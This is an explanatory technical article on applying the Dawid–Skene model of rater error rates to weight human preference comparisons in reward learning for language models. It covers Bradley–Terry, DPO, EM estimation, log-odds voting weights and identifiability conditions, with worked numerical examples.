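# Dawid–Skene estimates of rater reliability as weights in reward learning

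## Why would reward learning need to know how reliable each rater is?

Reward learning trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. They show people, called raters, two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the kind of answer the raters pick. Each pair of outputs they judge is called a comparison. Raters differ in care, skill and taste, but the usual training methods ignore these differences. One way to account for them is to use the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical model from 1979 that estimates each rater's error rates without an answer key. Votes from raters with low estimated error rates can then count for more.

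### From comparisons to a trained model

InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built in 2022 by further training its language model GPT-3, is a well-documented case. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A contractor saw a prompt (the user's request) with four to nine outputs and ranked them, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The contractors worked from written instructions and tried to infer what the person who wrote the prompt had wanted.

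Other developers collect comparisons differently. Raters using Anthropic's early interface graded on an eight-point scale with no tie, while visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena could choose a tie. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on these methods, almost everyone reduces the grades to one "chosen" and one "rejected" output, so much of that detail is lost before training.

To get from such pairs to scores, developers usually assume a rule from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Each output has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

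P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that raters pick A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

A reward model produces these scores for outputs it has never seen. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the standard method, which adds a small layer that outputs a single number to a language model, then fits the whole model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. This means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For one comparison, the loss, which is the quantity to minimise, is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose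 A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their argument starts from the penalty. For any given scores, the best language model under that penalty gives each answer its starting probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Run backwards, this means that a language model's own probabilities imply a score for each answer:

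r(answer) = β ln(π(answer)/π₀(answer)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under the starting model. Both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference goes directly into the Bradley–Terry loss, and training adjusts the language model itself. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implied score difference is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance of the observed choice. The loss is still high, so training continues to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

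Developers still use direct preference optimization (DPO). *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, describes a DPO stage with more than 200,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses, and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models that relied on the method. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers can train on the result of that check instead of on human preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that even developers who do this stress the need for human feedback on other tasks, and Microsoft AI (2026) says that its model MAI-Thinking-1 learns to follow human preference signals, among other things.

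### What equal treatment does

None of these formulas includes a term for the rater. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) point out in *Crowd-PrefRL* that most methods treat many people's judgements as if one person had made them.

Suppose five raters compare A with B and three of them pick A. Before training, developers often keep only the winner and discard the count. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that a 3-to-2 vote then has exactly the same effect as a 5-to-0 vote. This is true of the loss −ln σ(r(A) − r(B)), which, once A is recorded as chosen, keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, however narrow the vote was. If a developer instead keeps all five votes as separate examples, the loss for a 3-to-2 vote is smallest where σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals 3/5, at a gap of about 0.41, while the loss for a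 5-to-0 vote still keeps falling as the gap widens.

In practice, keeping every vote seems to help less than this arithmetic suggests. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Bradley–Terry reward models on either the majority labels or all the individual votes from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several raters judged each pair of outputs. They then tested whether a small gap between the two outputs' scores identifies the comparisons on which raters sharply disagreed. All four models had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, which scores 0.5 (perfect detection scores 1).

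Keeping every vote also gives careless raters as much influence as careful ones. Suppose that in the 3-to-2 vote above, the three raters who picked A are right 60% of the time, while the two who picked B are right 90% of the time. Suppose also that they err independently and that, before the vote, A and B were equally likely to be the better output. If A is better, this pattern of votes has probability 0.6³ × 0.1², or 0.00216. If B is better, the probability is 0.4³ × 0.9², or 0.05184. B is therefore 24 times as likely as A to be the better output, even though it lost the vote.

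This is the basic reason to know how reliable each rater is, and it is a strong one as long as there is a fact about which output is truly better.

### Three explanations of one vote

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. In a hypothetical vote by five raters, the longer answer wins 3 to 2.

The vote may contain error. Perhaps the long answer includes a false claim about silver, and the three raters who chose it skimmed past it. All five would accept that the short answer is better if someone showed them the mistake. Raters can be erratic. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies out of 100. They found 683 pairs of closely similar items scored by the same rater, and in 136 of those pairs the two scores differed by at least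 15 points. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to see what preference those scores could reflect, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that in such cases there may be none.

A three-to-two vote may also accurately record sincere disagreement, with three people preferring a thorough answer, two preferring a short one, and nobody making a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that raters diverged on 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In samples of these disagreements, they listed verbosity as a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Factual errors and other defects in the outputs, which some raters may miss or forgive, contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. Taste therefore seems to matter a great deal, but these percentages depend on the researchers'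 own interpretation of why raters disagreed, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately when they sorted the same examples.

A rater may also misreport a preference strategically. Perhaps four of the five raters found the long answer more useful, but one of those four thinks chatbots are already too wordy, expects the other raters to reward length, and votes for the short answer to compensate. The vote is then 3 to 2 instead of 4 to 1. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call this "strategic voting", a term from the study of elections, and warn that developers who face it can no longer assume that feedback shows what raters actually prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a less mild motive, in which raters misreport to spread narratives they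 favour, and *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) adds that raters who give feedback week after week have more opportunity to misreport.

The count of 3 to 2 is the same in every case. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general result of this kind for anonymous votes in which each rater must pick one output. Vote shares identify the average preference but not how much of the disagreement is stable. A large population might split 60 to 40 because every rater is undecided and picks A 60% of the time, or because 60% of raters always pick A and the other 40% always pick B. Either way, two raters drawn at random disagree 48% of the time, and no number of anonymous votes can distinguish the two populations.

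Asking the same rater the same question twice does separate undecided raters from settled ones. Undecided raters contradict themselves 48% of the time and settled raters never do, provided that they judge afresh instead of remembering their first answer. But a rater who votes strategically will probably repeat the same vote. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about raters who read "helpful" in an unintended way, since those who apply their reading consistently will pass a consistency check. Developers can also ask for reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) attached explicit criteria to contested prompts so that others could inspect why a crowd preferred one output.

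### Two questions a weight might answer

A developer might weight raters unequally to reflect how often each one is right or how much each one's preference should count. These purposes are easy to confuse because both produce a single number for each rater.

The case for estimating a rater's reliability depends on what the rater was told to do. InstructGPT's contractors had to follow OpenAI's instructions and work out what the user meant, so a contractor could fail at the task, and it makes sense to ask how often each one did. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 raters in five countries who were asked for their own opinions rather than to apply an outside standard. These raters can be careless, but it is much less clear what it would mean for them to be wrong.

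In many real cases, it is hard to tell whether raters disagree because some made mistakes or because they have different preferences. Ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts both judged the comparisons in MultiPref. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 comparisons where each group agreed internally. Giving the experts more weight corrects errors if they noticed mistakes that the crowdworkers missed, but if they merely prefer a drier style, it is a decision about whom the model should please. Ouyang and colleagues suggest making that kind of decision when they say that developers may want a minority group's raters to count for more on text that disproportionately affects that group. Weighting raters by how much they agree with others may well make that group's raters count for less.

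Whichever question a developer has in mind, the data must show who cast each vote, because a rater's pattern of mistakes or tastes becomes visible only across many comparisons. Several raters must also judge the same comparison so that their votes can be checked against each other. Meeting both requirements costs money, which is why most InstructGPT comparisons went to a single contractor, even though the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

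Public datasets are often no better. Chhan and colleagues report that datasets suited to studying diverse preferences typically don't have both rater identifiers and several votes per comparison. Jha had the same problem with PRISM, which assigns one participant to each conversation, and with HelpSteer2, which came with combined scores and no rater identities, although Zhang and colleagues have released the individual judgements behind those scores. Repeated judgements of the same output by the same rater are even scarcer. The more widely used datasets seldom include them, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to build their tests largely from prompts that happened to be similar.

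## How does the Dawid–Skene model infer true answers and error rates together?

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate true answers and raters' error rates together, without an answer key. A developer who knew the true answers could count each rater's mistakes, and one who knew the error rates could work out the most probable answers, but at the start the developer knows neither. Dawid and Skene worked on medical records, where a patient's "true" response may be unavailable.

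Their data came from five anaesthetists, who read a standard form for each of the same 45 patients and graded the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist read every form three times, several weeks apart, and the others read each form once, which makes 315 ratings. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted a Bayesian version of the model to these ratings and estimated that about 38% of patients belonged in category 1, 41% in category 2, 14% in category 3 and 8% in category 4. They also estimated that when a patient belonged in category 1, the anaesthetist who read the forms three times answered 1 about 86% of the time and 2 about 10% of the time. For 40 of the 45 patients, almost no doubt remained about the category, but one patient had a 40% chance of belonging in category 1 and a 60% chance of belonging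 in category 2. These estimates came from the ratings and a weak prior assumption that the anaesthetists do better than chance.

### How the model describes a vote

In reward learning, comparisons take the place of patients. Each comparison has a latent label, A or B, for the output that is truly better. The class frequencies f(A) and f(B) are the shares of comparisons with each label. Each rater has a confusion matrix, with one row for each latent label. This one belongs to a hypothetical rater who leans towards A:

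| Latent label | Probability of answering A | Probability of answering B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The rater is right 90% of the time when A is better, but only 60% of the time when B is better.

Category 1 meant the same thing for every patient, but "A" may just be whichever output the developer listed first. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, point out that confusion matrices don't directly apply to multiple-choice questions whose options change from item to item. A developer can get around this by giving the letters a fixed meaning. The matrix above describes a habit of picking the left output if A is always the one on the left of the screen, or a bias towards length if A is always the longer one.

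The model also assumes that raters err independently once the latent label is fixed, and the accuracy of its estimates depends heavily on this assumption. Under it, if B is better, one rater's mistaken vote for A does not make a second rater more likely to make the same mistake. A persuasive false claim in A would break the assumption, because it could fool both raters. The assumption is doubtful even for the anaesthetists' data, because the model treats three readings of one form by one person as three separate pieces of evidence.

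Independence means that the probabilities of the separate votes multiply. Write Cⱼ(k, l) for the probability that rater j answers l when the latent label is k, and yᵢⱼ for the answer that rater j gave on comparison i. The likelihood, which is the probability of all the votes under the model, is

L = Πᵢ Σₖ f(k) Πⱼ Cⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

The inner product covers the raters who judged the comparison. The sum covers both possible latent labels, because nobody observes the true one, and the outer product covers all the comparisons. In the earlier 3-to-2 vote, three raters with accuracy 0.6 chose A and two with accuracy 0.9 chose B. With equal class frequencies, that comparison contributes a factor of ½ × 0.00216 + ½ × 0.05184 = 0.027 to the outer product.

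A developer fits the model by searching for the class frequencies and confusion matrices that maximize L. With K possible answers, each matrix has K(K − 1) free numbers (*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, 2013). That is 12 for each anaesthetist and 60 for all five, which is a lot to estimate from 315 ratings. Comparisons with two possible answers need only 2 per rater.

### How EM alternates between labels and error rates

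L is hard to maximise directly because the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into separate terms for each rater. If the latent labels were known, the sum would disappear and the best estimates would be simple counts. Expectation–maximization (EM) replaces the missing labels with probabilities and uses those in the counts.

The E-step holds the error rates fixed and applies Bayes' rule to each comparison. The posterior label, which is the probability that comparison i has latent label k, is

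qᵢ(k) = f(k) Πⱼ Cⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ f(m) Πⱼ Cⱼ(m, yᵢⱼ)

The M-step holds the posterior labels fixed and chooses the error rates that maximise the expected log-likelihood:

Σᵢ Σₖ qᵢ(k) [ln f(k) + Σⱼ ln Cⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)]

Now each row of each matrix has its own terms. For one rater and one latent label k, they are n(A) ln C(k, A) + n(B) ln C(k, B), where n(A) adds up qᵢ(k) over the comparisons on which the rater answered A, and n(B) does the same for B. The two probabilities must sum to one, and under that constraint the maximum is where they are proportional to n(A) and n(B). Therefore

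Cⱼ(k, l) = (sum of qᵢ(k) where rater j answered l) / (sum of qᵢ(k) over all comparisons that rater j judged)

By the same argument, f(k) is the average of qᵢ(k) over all comparisons. A comparison with a posterior label of 0.7 for A counts as 0.7 of a comparison in the A row and 0.3 of a comparison in the B row.

Repeating the two steps never lowers the likelihood. *BayesPath* (2026), which adapts the model for an AI system that reads pathology slides, gives the standard argument. Write aᵢ(k) for f(k) Πⱼ Cⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ). Because the logarithm curves downwards, any set of probabilities qᵢ(k) satisfies

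ln Σₖ aᵢ(k) ≥ Σₖ qᵢ(k) ln(aᵢ(k)/qᵢ(k))

The left side, summed over comparisons, is ln L. The two sides are equal when aᵢ(k)/qᵢ(k) is the same for every k, and the E-step chooses the probabilities qᵢ(k) that meet this condition. The M-step then maximizes the right side. Because the left side can't be smaller than the right, ln L does not decrease. In the *BayesPath* experiments, the procedure found the system's main misreadings, including a tendency to mistake heart tissue for muscle, without using any true labels.

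### Two rounds by hand

Suppose three raters, P, Q and R, judge the same 16 comparisons. The table groups the comparisons by which rater disagreed with the other two, and shows the probability that the majority's answer is right.

| Who disagrees | Comparisons | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 1 | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| R alone | 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.861 |
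| Q alone | 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.861 |
| P alone | 2 | 1 | 0.563 | 0.442 |

In each row of the table, the majority chose A on half of the comparisons and B on the other half. This symmetry keeps both class frequencies at ½ and makes each rater equally accurate on both latent labels, so one number can describe each rater's accuracy.

Estimation usually starts by treating the majority answer as correct. P disagrees with the majority on 2 of the 16 comparisons, and Q and R on 4 each. The first M-step therefore gives P an accuracy of 14/16, or 0.875, and gives Q and R 0.75 each. On the two comparisons where P disagrees with both Q and R, the votes have probability 0.125 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.0703, if Q and R are right, and 0.875 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0547, if P is right. The majority answer is still more likely, with a posterior label of 0.0703/(0.0703 + 0.0547), or 0.563.

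In the second round, P's accuracy becomes the average probability that P was right:

(6 × 0.984 + 8 × 0.875 + 2 × 0.437)/16 = 0.861

The same calculation for Q gives

(6 × 0.984 + 4 × 0.875 + 4 × 0.125 + 2 × 0.563)/16 = 0.689

R's accuracy is also 0.689. All three estimates have fallen because the majority's answer is no longer certain, but Q's and R's have fallen much further than P's. When P disagrees with Q and R, the votes now have probability 0.0659 if Q and R are right and 0.0831 if P is right. The posterior probability of the majority's answer therefore drops to 0.442, and the model favors P's answer.

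Further rounds widen the gap. From this start, EM converges to an accuracy of exactly 1 for P and 0.625 for Q and R, the rate at which each agrees with P. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", and here it is very slow. Near the end, each round closes less than 2% of the remaining distance between P's estimate and 1.

Sixteen comparisons are too few to be certain that P never errs. They show only that P agrees with the others more than the others agree with each other. Pullin and colleagues warn that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and note examples in the original 1979 results.

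The fractional counts matter in this example. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) describes a quicker algorithm that replaces each posterior label with the single most probable answer. On this table, that algorithm would stop after round 1, because the majority's answer is still the most probable one for every item and the next M-step would return the same accuracies.

### Why the starting point matters

EM never lowers the likelihood from one step to the next, so it can stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022), which uses the model to combine automatic seizure detectors, notes that Dawid and Skene's method finds a local maximum.

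Suppose raters 1, 2 and 3 always vote together, and raters 4 and 5 always vote together. Each group picks A half the time, and the two groups agree on half of the comparisons. Starting from the majority vote, EM converges to a solution in which the first three raters are always right and the other two guess. The votes on each comparison then have probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, where the first ½ is the class frequency and the others come from the two guessers. If EM instead starts with raters 4 and 5 as always right and the others as guessers, it stays there, although the probability per comparison is only 1/16. Over 100 comparisons, the first solution makes the votes 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the second. The usual remedy is to run EM from several starts and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. Even that doesn't prove that the three raters are right, since they may share a mistake.

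Swapping the names of the latent labels and adjusting every rater's error rates to match leaves the likelihood unchanged, but a rater who was right 90% of the time becomes one who is wrong 90% of the time. The votes alone therefore can't determine which solution is right. Starting from majority-vote labels usually leads to the one in which most raters do better than chance. *SkillAggregation* (2024), which combines judgements from several language models, draws the starting accuracies at random between 0.5 and 1. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses 400 human-labelled examples to set the starting values for two language models that classify code comments. Those examples probably matter a lot, because when two raters disagree, their votes don't show which of them is wrong.

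EM makes no progress if it starts with every posterior label at ½. The M-step then gives each rater a confusion matrix with two identical rows, so the votes carry no information about the latent labels, and the next E-step returns ½ for every comparison.

### How the posterior becomes a weighted vote

The one-coin model simplifies this by giving each rater j a single accuracy pⱼ, whichever output is better. It suits comparisons well because it doesn't depend on which output is called A and which B. Braylan and colleagues describe the 2012 method ZenCrowd as a simplified Dawid–Skene model with one reliability parameter per rater, although its inventors didn't refer to Dawid–Skene when they proposed it. The one-coin M-step, as in the hand calculation, sets a rater's accuracy to the average posterior probability of the answers that the rater gave.

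The E-step becomes especially simple. A vote for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(qᵢ(A)/qᵢ(B)) = ln(f(A)/f(B)) + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ ln(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ))

Here vᵢⱼ is +1 if rater j voted for A and −1 if rater j voted for B. The posterior log-odds are the prior log-odds plus a weighted sum of the votes, in which a rater with accuracy p has weight ln(p/(1 − p)). A rater with accuracy 0.9 has a weight of 2.197, and one with accuracy 0.6 has a weight of 0.405. In the 3-to-2 vote, B receives 2 × 2.197 and A receives 3 × 0.405. The difference is about 3.18, or ln 24, which matches the earlier odds of 24 to 1. A rater who guesses has a weight of 0, and a rater with accuracy 0.3 has a weight of −0.847, so that rater's vote for one output counts towards the other.

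With full confusion matrices, the result is still a weighted voting rule, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) observes, but the weight can depend on which answer the rater gives. For the rater who leans towards A, a vote for A adds ln(0.9/0.4), or 0.81, to the log-odds of A, while a vote for B subtracts ln(0.6/0.1), or 1.79. The rater's vote therefore counts more than twice as much when it goes against that leaning.

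### When the best rater should decide alone

The same weights appear in a classic result about group decisions. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, considered people with "identical objectives" but different abilities who must choose between two options. They proved that when each person's accuracy p is known, the best rule is always a weighted majority vote with weights ln(p/(1 − p)), as *Ranking of weighted majority rules* restates the theorem. A group is right most often if it picks the more probable option given the votes, and the weighted sum identifies that option. The theorem assumes that votes are independent, that both options are equally likely to be right beforehand, and that mistakes in either direction are equally bad.

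The theorem assumes that rater accuracies are known, but Dawid–Skene estimates them, so errors in the estimates become errors in the weights. The theorem also assumes "identical objectives", so it does not cover raters who want different things from the outputs, even if someone has measured their consistency perfectly.

Three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have weights of 2.197, 1.386 and 0.847. The two weaker raters have a combined weight of 2.233, just enough to outvote the best one. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, also write the rule as a comparison of multiplied odds, which here are 4 × 2.33, or 9.33, for the two weaker raters and 9 for the best one. When the two weaker raters disagree with the best one, they are right only 50.9% of the time. Any two raters can outvote the third, so the optimal rule is a simple majority vote.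 It is right 90.2% of the time, barely more than the best rater's 90%.

If the third rater's accuracy drops to 0.65, its weight is 0.619. The two weaker raters then have a combined weight of 2.005, less than the best rater's 2.197, so the best rater decides every comparison alone. A simple majority would be right only 88.9% of the time, compared with 90% for the best rater. Following the best rater becomes the better rule when the third rater's accuracy falls below about 0.692. With three raters who all do better than chance, only simple majority and following the best rater can be optimal. *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules* gives the corresponding conditions for larger groups.

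A small error in the third rater's estimated accuracy can therefore change whose votes decide the answer, but this has little effect near the threshold, where the two rules perform almost equally well. Even when the best rater's vote decides the answer, the weaker raters' votes help estimate how likely it is to be right. The chosen answer has a 98.5% chance of being right if all three agree, but only 54.8% if the best rater disagrees with the other two. A developer can preserve this difference by keeping the posterior labels rather than only the winning answer.

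How the weights are calculated can matter a great deal. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated five expert raters with accuracies from 0.85 to 0.97, five mediocre ones from 0.58 to 0.72, and two adversarial ones from 0.35 to 0.50. With three, five or seven votes on each of 1,500 items, Dawid–Skene recovered the true answer six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. A simpler rule added 0.1 to a rater's weight after each agreement with the consensus and subtracted 0.1 after each disagreement, within limits of 0 and 2. It did no better than majority vote with three votes per item, and was only about two points better with seven. Both expert and mediocre raters usually agreed with the consensus, so their weights rose to the upper limit. Log-odds weights would have distinguished the two groups, since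 accuracies of 0.9 and 0.65 correspond to weights of 2.197 and 0.619.

These votes were simulated to follow the model's assumptions, so the test favours Dawid–Skene. Without the adversarial raters, its lead over majority vote shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. Braylan and colleagues report that earlier benchmark studies also found it among the top performers across datasets.

### Priors, difficulty and learned classifiers

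Later versions of the model often add a prior distribution for each row of each confusion matrix, which stops a few votes from producing certainty. The prior is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which works roughly like adding imaginary votes to the data. By default, Pullin and colleagues add the equivalent of eight votes per row, 60% of them correct. If a developer knew the latent labels and P had been right on 7 of the 8 comparisons where A was better, this prior would lower the estimate of P's accuracy in that row from 0.875 to (7 + 4.8)/(8 + 8), or 0.74.

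*Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, in the guide to the statistical programming language Stan, notes that flat priors give the same answer as Dawid and Skene's algorithm. It recommends priors that favour raters who do better than chance, which also make one mirror-image solution more probable than the other. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, instead constrain the model to exclude adversarial raters or, where necessary, to allow them.

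A developer can also average over many plausible sets of error rates instead of using only the most probable set. Pullin and colleagues tried both approaches on the anaesthetists' data and reached the same broad conclusions, but the most probable set gave estimates closer to 0 and 1, which they consider overconfident. Another option is a hierarchical prior, which pulls each rater's estimated error rates towards a typical pattern estimated across raters. This should be especially useful when many raters have judged only a few comparisons each.

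Dawid and Skene's model has no term for difficulty, so a mistake on a hard comparison lowers a rater's estimated reliability as much as a mistake on an easy one. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), address this with a model called GLAD, in which

P(rater j is right on comparison i) = σ(αⱼβᵢ)

Here σ is the logistic function, αⱼ is the rater's ability, and βᵢ is a positive number that is smaller for harder comparisons. A rater with ability 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 62% when β is 0.25. A rater with negative ability tends to give the wrong answer.

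The log-odds weight in GLAD is αⱼβᵢ. On any one comparison, β multiplies every rater's weight by the same amount, so for fixed abilities and equal class frequencies, difficulty changes how certain the posterior label is but not which output wins. Difficulty can still affect the winner indirectly, because a rater who errs mainly on hard comparisons will receive a higher ability estimate. Han and colleagues also model how sharply each item separates good raters from bad ones and how easily raters can guess its answer.

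In reward learning, a comparison might be hard because the evidence is difficult to check or because the two outputs are almost equally good. GLAD represents both kinds of difficulty with a single number. Preference models with a rater parameter relate the second kind to the difference between the outputs' scores.

None of these models looks at the outputs themselves. In 2010, Raykar and colleagues published a method that learns a classifier together with the raters' error rates. In its two-answer form, the classifier examines an item's features, xᵢ, and gives a probability for each answer before counting any votes. That probability replaces the class frequency in the E-step. With one accuracy per rater, the posterior log-odds become

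ln(qᵢ(A)/qᵢ(B)) = w·xᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ ln(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ))

where w·xᵢ is the classifier's weighted sum of the features. The M-step updates the error rates as before and also refits the classifier to the new posterior labels. Raykar and colleagues used two accuracies per rater, one for each latent label, and allowed a prior on each.

The classifier links comparisons with similar features, so a comparison judged by only one rater can still provide evidence about that rater. This could help with datasets such as InstructGPT's, in which most comparisons went to a single contractor. But a poor classifier can make a good rater look unreliable. For example, if the classifier has learned to favour long answers, a rater who correctly prefers a short one will seem to have made a mistake, and the next round will give that rater's votes less weight.

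## When are the estimated error rates correct?

The Dawid–Skene method estimates a rater's accuracy only from how that rater's answers agree with those of the other raters. With three raters, it can recover all three accuracies exactly if their errors are independent and the developer can assume that raters are mostly right. If some raters tend to make the same mistakes, the method can rank the best rater below a worse one.

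### How agreement reveals accuracy

In the one-coin model, rater j has a single accuracy pⱼ. The latent label t is +1 if A is better and −1 if B is better, and the rater's answer yⱼ is +1 for A and −1 for B. The product yⱼt is +1 when the rater is right and −1 when the rater is wrong, so its average, sⱼ, is pⱼ − (1 − pⱼ) = 2pⱼ − 1. This average is 1 for a rater who is always right, 0 for one who guesses, and negative for one who does worse than chance.

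Nobody observes t, but it cancels in the product of two raters' answers, because t² = 1 and therefore y₁y₂ = (y₁t)(y₂t). If the raters err independently, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

E[y₁y₂] = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) = s₁s₂

A developer can measure the left side. The product y₁y₂ is +1 when the raters agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average is twice their agreement rate minus one.

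Two raters aren't enough. If they agree 74% of the time, s₁s₂ is 0.48, which fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 but also 0.98 and 0.75. A third rater adds one unknown and two equations. Suppose that raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comparisons, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. Then s₁s₂ = 0.48, s₁s₃ = 0.32 and s₂s₃ = 0.24, so

s₁² = (s₁s₂)(s₁s₃)/(s₂s₃) = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64

So s₁ = 0.8, and rater 1's accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives s₂ = 0.6 and s₃ = 0.4, so the accuracies of raters 2 and 3 are 0.8 and 0.7.

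Each equation involves only two raters, so two votes per comparison are enough in principle, as long as every pair of raters shares some comparisons. With one vote per comparison, as in most of InstructGPT's data, there are no agreement rates to use. The equations also fail if rater 3 guesses at random. Rater 3 then agrees with each of the others half the time, so the formula for s₁² becomes 0/0 and the equations determine only the product s₁s₂.

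The same structure extends to larger groups of classifiers. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) starts from the table of covariances between classifiers' answers. Each off-diagonal entry is the product of two numbers, one for each classifier in the pair. Apart from the diagonal, the rows are therefore all proportional to the same list of numbers, and the accuracies can be recovered from that list.

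### The reversed solution

The equation s₁² = 0.64 has a second solution, s₁ = −0.8, which gives s₂ = −0.6 and s₃ = −0.4, and so accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. This is the mirror-image solution described earlier. Collecting more votes can't rule it out, because both solutions give the same agreement rates.

The developer therefore needs an assumption from outside the data, usually that most raters beat chance. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses a slightly different assumption for the one-coin model, that the raters' average accuracy is at least ½. If the estimated accuracies average less than ½, its algorithm replaces each estimate p with 1 − p. This works for two raters with accuracy 0.95 and three with accuracy 0.4, because their average is 0.62, even though most of them do worse than chance. It fails for two raters at 0.9 and three at 0.2, whose average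 is 0.48. The algorithm would then estimate the good raters' accuracy as 0.1 and the bad raters' as 0.8.

A few comparisons with known answers can replace the assumption. If all three raters in the example get one such comparison right, that result is 84 times as likely if their accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 as if they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Braylan and colleagues note that known answers are particularly useful when each item has few votes, and cite an argument that known answers are essential when raters are generally unreliable or share a bias. In reward learning, a developer could make such a comparison by adding an arithmetic mistake to one of two identical outputs. But raters who catch planted mistakes may still be worse than chance on comparisons where the wrong answer is more persuasive.

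### What the general theorems guarantee

With full confusion matrices, three raters have six error rates, and the class frequency is a seventh unknown. Their votes form eight possible patterns, whose probabilities sum to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. Having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) uses a theorem by J. Kruskal to give a condition that does.

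The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Let I₁, I₂ and I₃ be the Kruskal ranks of three raters' confusion matrices, and suppose that there are r latent labels, each with a positive frequency. If the raters err independently, the exact probabilities of the vote patterns determine all the error rates and class frequencies, up to renaming the labels, whenever

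I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

A comparison has two latent labels, so the right side is 6. Each matrix has only two rows, so its rank is at most 2, and all three ranks must equal 2. Every rater's answers must therefore depend on which output is better. If a rater picks the left output 70% of the time regardless of which is better, the two rows of that rater's matrix are identical and its rank is 1, which lowers the sum to 5.

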